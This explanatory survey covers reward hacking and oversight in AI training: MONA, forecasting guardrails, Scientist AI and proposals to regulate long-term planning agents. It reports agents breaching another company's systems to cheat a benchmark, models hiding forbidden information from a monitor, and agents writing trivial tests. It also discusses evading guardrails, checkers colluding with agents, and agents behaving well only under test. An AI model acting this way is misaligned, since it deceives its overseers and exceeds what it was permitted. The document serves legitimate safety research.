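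This was a much larger operation than earlier cheating on the same benchmark. Jingxuan He, one of the benchmark's creators, told Doan and Anderson in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that models had previously cheated only within the test environment and the materials provided. This time the models entered another company's systems.

The incident resembles the altered meter in that the agents did a lot of work for no immediate reward to get a better score later. But some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, which a contractor that cared only about its own reported earnings wouldn't do. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in some situations, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Not every agent joined the attack, and at least one recognised it as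 malicious and decided to avoid it.

The investigation also can't show whether the agents had aims that extended beyond their tasks. It didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators couldn't run experiments on the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use. OpenAI has said its agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate those earlier cases, so we can't tell from their report whether any correction after May reduced the behaviour or only made it harder to notice.

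Commenters on the report's LessWrong page criticised these limits and OpenAI's right to remove non-public information. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and say that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions.

The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyse the transcripts, most of which were too long for people to read in full. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and the investigators weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but doesn't expect that to remain true of future models.

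## Training one step at a time on human foresight

Developers can also miss reward hacking during training, and so fail to penalise it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to discourage some of the hacking they miss, called "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". The agent learns only from the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later.

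MONA targets *multi-step* reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get a reward it doesn't deserve. Altering the meter is an example because the contractor gives up its pay in week 1 to get false readings in weeks 2 to 4.

### The procedure and its objective

Each round of training has four stages:

1. The agent works through some tasks, and a program records every situation and action.
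2. An overseer scores each action by how much it seems to help with the rest of the task, without looking at what it later led to. This score is the *approval*.
3. The program cuts the record into episodes of one step each. The reward for each episode is the step's immediate reward plus its approval.
4. The learning algorithm updates the agent on these one-step episodes.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent in state s to take the action a with the highest value of

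r(s, a) + E[γr(s′, a′) + γ²r(s″, a″) + …]

MONA trains it to take the action with the highest value of

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is the approval. The first formula counts the rewards that the agent goes on to collect, and the second replaces them with the overseer's opinion of the agent's prospects. A MONA agent can still carry out long plans, because a far-sighted reward can produce far-sighted behaviour, but the foresight has to come from the overseer.

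Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to show which incentives MONA removes. They say an agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and that thing can affect the total that training maximises. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas MONA limits this to the immediate result of the action, the immediate reward and the approval. Training therefore doesn't reinforce a step for what it later makes possible, unless the overseer foresaw the benefit and approved of it.

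Suppose the client trains the contractor with MONA, in one-week steps. The overseer has never thought about meter tampering. It sees some unexplained commands that leave the ordering system broken, and expects them to lead to no useful service.

| | Meter reading in week 1 | Approval for weeks 2 to 4 | Reward under MONA | Four-week return under ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
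| Overhaul | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Alter the meter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The contractor learns to overhaul the system. It may still alter the meter by chance during training and get a reading of 6 in week 2, but the algorithm credits those 6 points to whatever the contractor did in week 2. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the tampering as long as it rates the commands that alter the meter lower than an overhaul, and any approval below 12 is enough.

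### Code written against the agent's own tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each setting, both methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier steps. Developers often already reward an agent's individual steps (*process supervision*), but they usually still train the agent to maximise the sum of those rewards.

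In the first setting, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, then wrote a program and was scored on how many of those tests the program passed. The overseer, a second, unchanging copy of the model, checked that each test was valid and correct, but its instructions didn't mention whether the tests covered the whole problem. The team trained on 649 problems, evaluated on 500, and ran each method ten times.

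Ordinary training led the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as ten tests that all had the same answer. A program that always returned that answer got a high score. These programs did badly on separate tests that the model hadn't written. The MONA models scored lower on their own tests and higher on the separate ones. The team shows these results in graphs, without exact figures. They also had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer, because Gemini was already too good at such problems for training to show any improvement.

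On the podcast AXRP in June 2025, Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, why a MONA model wouldn't also write trivial tests, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner answered that the model had little tendency to write them at the start, and that MONA gave it no reason to start doing so. He also suspected that the overseer slightly favoured more thorough tests, although its instructions covered only correctness. The team didn't try an overseer that judged correctness alone. The result therefore depends partly on what the model tries first and on an overseer with somewhat better judgement than its instructions required. Lindner considers this realistic, because a person might also find ten identical tests odd without knowing what was wrong with them.

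### Loan decisions and a blocked camera

In the second setting, the same model summarised invented loan applications and then made decisions from its summaries alone. The developers wanted the model to ignore one personal characteristic of the applicants, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned it. They built the data so that this characteristic always predicted the rewarded decision, while the best permitted information predicted it only 70% of the time.

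The models with ordinary training did better than the permitted information allowed, and the monitor rarely flagged them. Their performance fell sharply when the team changed only the forbidden characteristic in the applications, so they must have been passing that information to themselves in some hidden form. The MONA models reached about 70%, and the same change did not affect their performance.

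The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, then push both into the hole and score twice. A simulated overseer scores each move by how well an agent that never cheats could do from the resulting position. Blocking the camera wouldn't help such an agent, so it earns no extra approval.

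With a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in a single box. As the team let it take more future steps into account, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this took few moves. When the team added random errors to the overseer's scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but over a range of horizons it still did so without cheating. Lindner put this range at roughly 5 to 15 steps in one case, and said the errors did much less damage than he had expected.

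Filan pointed out that people also make systematic mistakes, and Lindner agreed that a consistent bias towards steps that set up a hack would be more serious than random errors. Whether overseers have such biases is an open question.

One experiment gives good evidence that MONA removes the incentive to block the camera as well as making the hack harder to find. The team started training with a neural network that already blocked the camera every time. MONA removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it needed to teach a new agent the right behaviour.

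### What a one-step learner can still do

MONA does not prevent hacks that earn reward within a single step. Some of the coding models wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The team discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. Flattering a user is another one-step hack, because the reply earns reward immediately.

The contractor could also hack its reward in one step if it could alter the meter on Monday so that it read 20 that same week. This would earn more than the 12 for the overhaul unless the overseer scored the alteration below −8. One-day steps would prevent this, because the alteration and Friday's reading would fall into different episodes.

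Choosing the length of a step is therefore a safety decision. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up something that people can't undo. For example, a research agent might work for an hour before someone judges its approach, rather than for a day before someone judges the result. A step can also be too short to judge. In the comments on a post about *MONA* (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah), a team member suggested that an agent using a computer could take perhaps 100 small actions per step, such as clicks, and thought the overseer should see the immediate result of each step to avoid simple mistakes.

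The agent also has a reason to make each step look better than it is. Overseers can ask the agent to explain its actions. This helps them approve good ideas they wouldn't have had themselves, but it gives the agent a chance to mislead them.

MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't carry out a hack that takes many steps. Each step might happen to look good to the overseer. An agent could also have acquired a long-term goal in some other way, and take a step now that commits it to pursuing that goal later. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a reasonable concern. MONA doesn't reward such behaviour, but the kind of agent that does well in training might still do it.

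The team couldn't prove that a longer horizon always brings an agent closer to the best long-term plan. In the paper's small example, one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 over three steps, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only one step takes the first path and ends with a total of 91. An agent that counts two steps takes the second path, because its first two rewards total 9 rather than −9, and ends with −91. Similarly, a short-sighted agent can stumble into a hack because the hack's first step happens to be rewarded. The team thinks this is much less dangerous than an agent searching for hacks.

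### Where the approval comes from

The most important design choice is how the overseer determines its approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six methods, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge the step |
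| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the forecast | It may foresee a high score without revealing that a hack would produce it |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the score | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Allows any hack that works in the simulator |
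| The agent finishes the task in reality | Gives the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases and used it for the main experiments. It gives the agent more freedom than the first, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have made or carried out.

An experiment with the loan task shows that the hack can return when approval depends on results, even if training is still myopic. To score each summary, the team had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from it, and used the outcome as the approval. This gave the agent an incentive to help the copy, though not its own later self. It soon learned to write summaries that swayed the copy's decisions according to the forbidden characteristic.

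Prediction markets are harder to classify because traders forecast a result without waiting for it. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's post lists them as an acceptable source of approval. A commenter objected that traders might correctly guess that a step will lead to a high score without anyone understanding why. One of the team agreed that, with a market, one could no longer accurately say that individual people understand the agent's strategy. The paper gives a similar warning about the loan task, where traders might spot the hidden information in a summary and bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing what the traders had seen.

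Filan described the danger as a middle range of knowledge, in which the overseer foresees that a step will lead to a high score but not how the agent will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the score won't reward the step, and one who also foresees the improper method can refuse to approve it. For example, an agent might set up a company or a computer program to maximise profit, and the overseer might correctly expect profits without knowing how the company or program would earn them. Lindner thinks the two safer cases are more likely when a person thinks a plan through, but he accepts that a prediction market could fall into the middle range.

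A learned outcome predictor can easily have the same problem, because its training rewards correct scores and not explanations of how they come about. If the client replaces the overseer with a predictor of future meter readings, and its training records include contractors who altered their meters, altering the meter will again earn the highest reward. If the records include no such cases, the predictor won't reward the hack at first. But the contractor will sometimes alter the meter by chance, and if the client retrains the predictor on those results, it will learn to predict the high readings. Retraining on actual results normally improves a predictor, but here it brings back the incentive that MONA was supposed to remove.

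### Heath's test of learned approval

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test learned approval. Heath first checked the original comparison against DeepMind's released result files. In those files, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath didn't retrain the agents for this comparison, so it confirms what the released data contain but isn't independent evidence. In Heath's own neural-network experiment, though, one of three ordinary runs never learned to cheat.

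Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with two simple classifiers trained on recorded play. One estimated the chance that a move belonged to an honest solution, and the other the chance that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run with this overseer, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases.

This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most versions only once. Longer training might produce a capable and honest agent, or it might bring the cheating back. The second classifier also needs examples that someone has labelled as hacks. Labelling them is easy in a grid with one known trick, but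 MONA is attractive mainly because it should work on hacks nobody has identified.

### The cost in performance

The main objection to MONA is that an agent trained with it can't learn a plan that no overseer would approve of, however good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought it was a blunder. AlphaGo could discover the move through ordinary training because winning at Go is perfectly defined, but a human overseer couldn't have foreseen how good it was. An agent trained on approval alone would probably never have learned it.

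The MONA paper accepts this drawback for systems far more capable than people, because people who can't understand a strategy also can't tell whether it is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the reward. It recommends MONA where the measure of success is imperfect and the overseer can't be sure of detecting every failure. For the systems of early 2025, it recommends better monitoring instead.

They also argue that the loss in performance may be smaller than it looks, because judging a plan is easier than inventing one. Lindner told Filan that he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent even though he wouldn't have thought of it. An agent trained on such judgements could become a better researcher than its overseer. Lindner thinks it could be superhuman and do valuable work, such as automating research on AI safety, though he doesn't claim that it would match the best that ordinary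 training could achieve with a well-defined reward.

Filan, who follows computer Go, wasn't sure that Move 37 supports the objection. When Lee Sedol returned to the board, he thought about the move for a long time, and commentators began to see its point. A panel of strong players might therefore have approved of it. Some of the unusual openings that Go programs play are harder to appreciate, but Filan thought looking about ten moves ahead was often enough to understand them, in a game of around 200 moves. He suggested training a Go program on approval at the level of a good amateur and measuring how far it surpassed that level. Lindner liked the idea, though he thought DeepMind was unlikely to do it. The experiment would test the objection directly, because the result of a game can't be hacked and any shortfall would be performance lost by using MONA.

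The existing experiments can't measure this drawback. MONA produced better programs than ordinary training, but the team had chosen a task in which ordinary training would go wrong. A commenter on the team's post asked for tests on tasks that weren't chosen for being easy to hack. Another asked whether the overseer could choose the actions itself. A team member replied that the models had improved during MONA training in both language tasks, so they had learned something beyond what the overseer could already do. The evidence from the coding task is weaker, because the agent had been told to program badly and the overseer had not.

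Collecting approval also costs money, and Lindner expects this cost to exceed any savings from the simpler training. However, MONA can need less data because it reinforces good first steps and the agent then explores from there.

A commenter asked why companies don't already use MONA to train agents if it can produce capable ones. A team member replied that there was little serious reward hacking at the time, and that ordinary training gets higher measured rewards. The Hugging Face attack has weakened the first reason, though there is no evidence that MONA would have prevented it. According to Lindner, chatbot training is already close to MONA because people usually rate one reply at a time and the model learns to improve that reply. The difference between MONA and ordinary training would matter most for agents that work on a task over many steps.

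### Tests on larger models

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, DeepMind's 2025 account of its safety plans, says that nobody had tried most methods of limiting optimisation on frontier systems, and describes MONA as a notable exception. But the language-model tests it refers to used Gemini 1.5 Flash on tasks of only two steps. Lindner said the team had hoped for much more realistic tests and had started with more complicated versions of the coding task. At the time, the models explored too poorly for reinforcement learning over many turns to work, with or without MONA. He expected this to be much easier by mid-2025, but the core team had by then moved on to other projects.

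Later work found the same problem in language models but didn't test this solution. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of small grid worlds into text. Each world has a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one, an agent can take a forbidden shortcut when its supervisor is away. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on that world's visible reward and 13.4 on its hidden score. When they trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward, the gap between the two scores grew. Crediting individual steps more precisely didn't close it.

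MONA changes which rewards can reinforce a step, so that last result isn't evidence against it. But preventing some of these hacks would take a good overseer as well as a short horizon. In a boat-racing world, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single arrow tile, collecting a reward each time instead of completing the circuit. Each reward arrives immediately, so a myopic agent would do the same unless the overseer's approval for moving on were worth more than the reward.

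## Using predictors to check actions, and limiting long-range planning

MONA changes how an agent learns. Developers can also change what they use the predictor for, or how far ahead they let a system plan.

### Forecasting as a veto

A *guardrail* is a program that checks each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. Most guardrails judge how the action looks at that moment, so they can miss harm that comes later. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes the whole computer's version of Python to get one project running. The project then runs, but programs that need the old version break, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system.

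Their guardrail, SafePred, uses a language model to forecast the effects of each action. The model receives the current screen, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety rules. It predicts the next screen, then predicts in general terms how the action will affect the rest of the task, such as whether it will create an irreversible problem. It doesn't simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable. If the predicted effects break the rules too badly, SafePred gives the agent an explanation, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action.

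On 100 computer tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which a GPT-4o agent followed the safety rules from 87% to 99%, and the share it completed from 22% to 35%. On WASP, where web pages contain hidden instructions from attackers, SafePred raised rule-following from 54.8% to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard, which judges only the current situation, reached 93% rule-following on both benchmarks.

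The evidence on delayed harm is much thinner. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involved long-term risks, and the unguarded agent already followed the rules in 41 of them. SafePred fixed the other three, but so did a general instruction to be safe. The difference was in useful work: the agent completed only one of the 44 tasks with the general instruction, ten with no guardrail and about 11 with SafePred. (The paper gives SafePred's rate on these tasks as 35%, but that is the figure for all 100 tasks, and the other results imply 25%.)

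*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained a guardrail model called Vanguard to make its own forecasts. Vanguard first writes a short summary of what the agent will probably do next, then reads it with the record so far and labels the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only the unsafe label stops the agent.

The team trained it on 75,180 examples from simulated runs, each cut at a decision point so they could compare the forecast with what followed. Half of the reward for a forecast depended on how well it matched the rest of the run, and half on whether it led to the right verdict. The table shows how often attacks or unsafe behaviour succeeded.

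| Benchmark | No guardrail | Best other guardrail | Vanguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 16.6% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 29.3% | 10.2% | 6.8% |
| AgentLAB | 28.8% | 12.3% | 8.8% |
| LPS-Bench | 84.2% | 32.3% | 7.5% |

On 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, the agent completed 68% both with and without Vanguard, compared with an average of 63% with the other guardrails. The largest safety gain was on LPS-Bench, which tests long plans, but the team didn't measure how much useful work the agent completed there, so stopping too many harmless runs would not have lowered a guardrail's score. The risk categories in Vanguard's training data also draw on the papers that introduced LPS-Bench and Agent-SafetyBench, which may have given it an advantage.

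Removing the forecasts at the time of use raised the average attack success rate on three of the benchmarks from 7.2% to 12.3%. With a summary of what actually happened next, the rate was 5.2%, so better forecasts could lower it from 7.2% by only about two points. Vanguard was much weaker early in a run. When it could see only the first quarter of each run, 28% of attacks succeeded, including half of those on LPS-Bench.

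### Speed and false alarms

A guardrail that writes out its forecasts can slow an agent down. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that SafePred, one such guardrail, takes 7 to 19 seconds per check, which adds 12 to 32 minutes to a task of 100 actions. Their own guardrail takes 25 milliseconds per check on average, or 2.5 seconds for the whole task.

DreamGuard is fast because it doesn't generate text. A language model converts each observation and action into numbers, and a small network uses them to update a running summary of the task. The network predicts how the proposed action will change this summary, then calculates one score for immediate harm and another for signs that harm is building up. Lin and colleagues used a set of safe runs to set the alarm threshold, choosing a level that only a small share of those runs ever exceeded.

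| Benchmark | Dangerous runs caught by DreamGuard | Safe runs stopped by DreamGuard | Dangerous runs caught by SafePred | Safe runs stopped by SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard did best on SafetyDrift, where risks build up over many steps, but it had trained on other runs from that benchmark. Judging by the percentages, the test set probably had only about 27 dangerous and 27 safe runs. SafePred did much worse here than in its developers' tests. This may be partly because Lin and colleagues counted only whether it raised an alarm, while in the original tests the agent could use SafePred's advice to try again.

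False alarms matter most when danger is rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 runs are dangerous. With the same detection and false-alarm rates it had on AgentDojo, DreamGuard would catch about eight of them but also stop about 290 safe runs, so only one alarm in 39 would be real. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 73% and a utility rate of 90%, the best combination among the guardrails compared.

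### Training an agent against its checker

None of the three teams trained an agent against its guardrail. But a guardrail is also a predictor, and a chooser that tries enough plans can find its mistakes. Suppose a guardrail blocks an attempt to alter the contractor's meter 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, a contractor that makes ten attempts has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Explaining each veto helps an honest agent find a safer action, but it could also help a dishonest agent learn to hide a harmful one.

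Training could make this worse. If the client penalises the contractor for every veto, the contractor may learn only to avoid detection, for example by altering the meter in small steps that each look harmless. The client could leave the guardrail's verdicts out of training and keep a second guardrail in reserve. If the first guardrail stops raising alarms while the second still raises them, the contractor has probably learned to get past the first.

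A checker with its own aims might also side with the agent it checks. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen considered a chain of reinforcement-learning agents in which weaker ones supervise stronger ones. If the strongest agent could seize control of the rewards, it could give every supervisor the maximum score. People couldn't offer the supervisors more than that, so Cohen doesn't expect them to stay loyal.

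### A predictor with no aims of its own

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a way to avoid that problem in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail on agents that others build despite the risks. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Scientist AI would forecast the consequences of installing it, and the wider system would add independent checks and controls.

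The design relies on two features of training. In *consequence-invariant* training, the developers don't reward the predictor for what its answers cause. This is meant to remove any incentive to improve its score by influencing events, as the forecaster could by making a shop's closure more certain. *Epistemic contextualisation* distinguishes facts from things that people have merely said. The predictor should then learn that people often write about wanting to survive, without learning to behave as if it wanted to survive. *AI Safety* suggests that imitating human drives could explain why some current models break safety rules to protect other AIs.

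*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from Bengio's team, adds a proof that, under two assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes more than a chosen level of harm when used with safeguards. To let a dangerous plan through, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof assumes that few predictors do this at the start of training, and that training doesn't directly encourage it.

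Much depends on these assumptions. Errors can be correlated without any hidden aim, as when the records of past contracts made overhauls look better than they were. A real predictor would need testing for such errors as well as for deception.

The proof also doesn't prevent anyone from adding a program that chooses actions, as the paper acknowledges. A short program could list possible actions, ask the predictor which is most likely to make a company rich, and carry out that action. WebDreamer came close to this by prompting GPT-4o, with no extra training. Building the predictor is much harder. In July, LawZero (2026), the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA and said that access to such resources would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

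Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a planner like this is "only one line of outer shell command away" from being dangerous. Carlsmith replies that the wrong command can make many things dangerous, and that a system people can misuse differs from one that would cause harm by itself. Scientist AI addresses only the risk of a system causing harm by itself. Protection against misuse depends on who controls the predictor. A company that runs it on its own computers can watch for users who rank thousands of actions by how well they serve a goal, but it can't do this if it publishes the model.

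### Using only short-horizon systems

Developers could also avoid building long-horizon agents. Carlsmith argues that much AI safety research doesn't need them. A system could look for bugs in a codebase, run short experiments, test another model's defences or write a research paper, and people and other AIs could judge each result fairly soon. Carlsmith also expects the critical period for this research to be worryingly short, so projects lasting many years may not be possible.

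One complication is that people want models to avoid causing distant harm even on short tasks. A company wants its model to refuse to help build a bomb, even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. Carlsmith suggests that people could often foresee such harm themselves by considering the effects of the model's proposals. Avoiding a particular disaster is also less demanding than achieving a particular success, because there are far more possible futures in which next year's drinking water is safe than in which a particular company makes a billion dollars.

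Yudkowsky favours a stronger objection, that stopping others from building dangerous AI might take a project so long and difficult that only a powerful long-term optimiser could complete it. Carlsmith gives this less weight, because the earlier billion-dollar plan example suggests that people could supervise a project they couldn't have planned. Carlsmith's doubts about that example apply here too, including about whether people can check the most important work. Even work that people can check may not be good enough, as METR found with model-designed evaluations.

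Cohen's Boxed Myopic AI proposal enforces a short horizon physically. A person talks to the agent in a sealed room, and the agent's episode ends before the door can open. The agent may understand how its advice will affect the world, but nothing that happens outside can change its reward. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that this would be inconvenient for some applications. It also works only if the agent learns to care about reward within the episode, and training on short episodes doesn't guarantee that.

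Barak and Edelman see short-horizon systems as a defence against long-horizon ones. They argue that a hostile AI with long-term goals would face people who have powerful short-term AIs. These AIs could monitor other AIs, find security flaws and help write software mathematically proved to be secure. Better security would also protect against human attackers, so it would be useful even if no hostile AI appeared. They think developers may also be able to extract useful short-horizon parts from long-horizon systems, and point out that ideas from AlphaZero helped improve the chess program Stockfish.

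A commenter objected that short-term goals can still be hard to specify. In a conflict between people with short-horizon systems and a long-horizon AI, someone would have to define exactly what counts as hacking or preventing it. Vanguard shows that part of the defence is feasible. In its tests, an 8-billion-parameter model made a 32-billion-parameter agent safer by checking one step at a time, though the agent wasn't trying to evade the checks.

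### Regulating long-term planning agents

Voluntary limits don't stop developers who ignore them. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, therefore proposed that governments ban sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents* by law and strictly control the resources needed to build them. According to a library summary of the article, developers would also have to report relevant work to the authorities.

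They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. The four-week contractor would qualify if four weeks counted as long. A Scientist AI wouldn't qualify unless someone added a component to choose between plans. A one-week learner that receives four-week forecasts as its reward is a harder case, because it trains on one-week episodes but its developers designed it to choose for the four-week period. A law based only on the length of training episodes would not cover it.

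Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent built to maximise reward has a strong incentive to stop people from withholding it. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless, or even "magnificent", but says nobody yet knows how to tell which ones. He would relax the ban once researchers could identify them.

In their view, testing can't settle whether an agent would escape human control, because the tester has to give it a chance to escape. If the chance is real, the agent might succeed, and if it is fake, a sufficiently capable agent might notice and behave well until its developers release it. Cohen warns that fake tests could work for years, and in hundreds of papers, before failing on the first agent that recognizes they are fake.

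The attack on Hugging Face supports the first half of this argument, since agents under test reached another company's systems. It also shows that tests can still reveal dangerous behaviour in agents that don't hide it. That makes testing worthwhile for now, but if a more capable agent passed the tests, that would be weak evidence that it was safe.

A regulator would also need to measure capability. Cohen suggests listing dangerous abilities and estimating how much computing a developer would need to produce them. Systems trained with less than that amount, perhaps 10³⁰ operations or more, would be exempt. He admits that this measure is crude and would block some harmless systems. It also regulates the predictor, which uses most of the computing, while the definition depends on the chooser, which uses little. A strict limit could therefore block a Scientist AI, and a loose one could let someone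 turn a permitted predictor into a planner.

Cohen would also exempt systems that purely imitate people, because their actions would be no more effective than a person's, however much calculation went into them. He acknowledges that retraining might unlock greater abilities. *AI Safety* raises a different concern, that systems imitating people can copy human drives as well as human limits. The exemption also fits fewer leading models than it did in 2024, when Cohen thought chatbots got most of their strength from imitation, because developers have since used reinforcement learning on tasks that last for hours.

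California's SB 1047, a bill under debate at the time of the interview, instead covered AI that caused mass casualties or at least half a billion dollars in damage. Cohen said the bill had almost nothing to do with losing control of AI, and the governor later vetoed it. *Position* (2025), by Osogami, notes that existing rules rely on training compute and proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. These sequences would be easier to observe than a planning horizon, but an agent can take many actions without looking far ahead, or start a ten-year plan with a single action.

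Seán Boddy and Joshua Joseph want regulators to measure agency itself by examining a model's internal activity. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), where both work, their proposals include limits for particular uses, insurance prices that depend on measured agency, and a hard upper limit. Regulators would have to apply any such measure to the whole system, because the part that chooses actions may be ordinary code outside the model.
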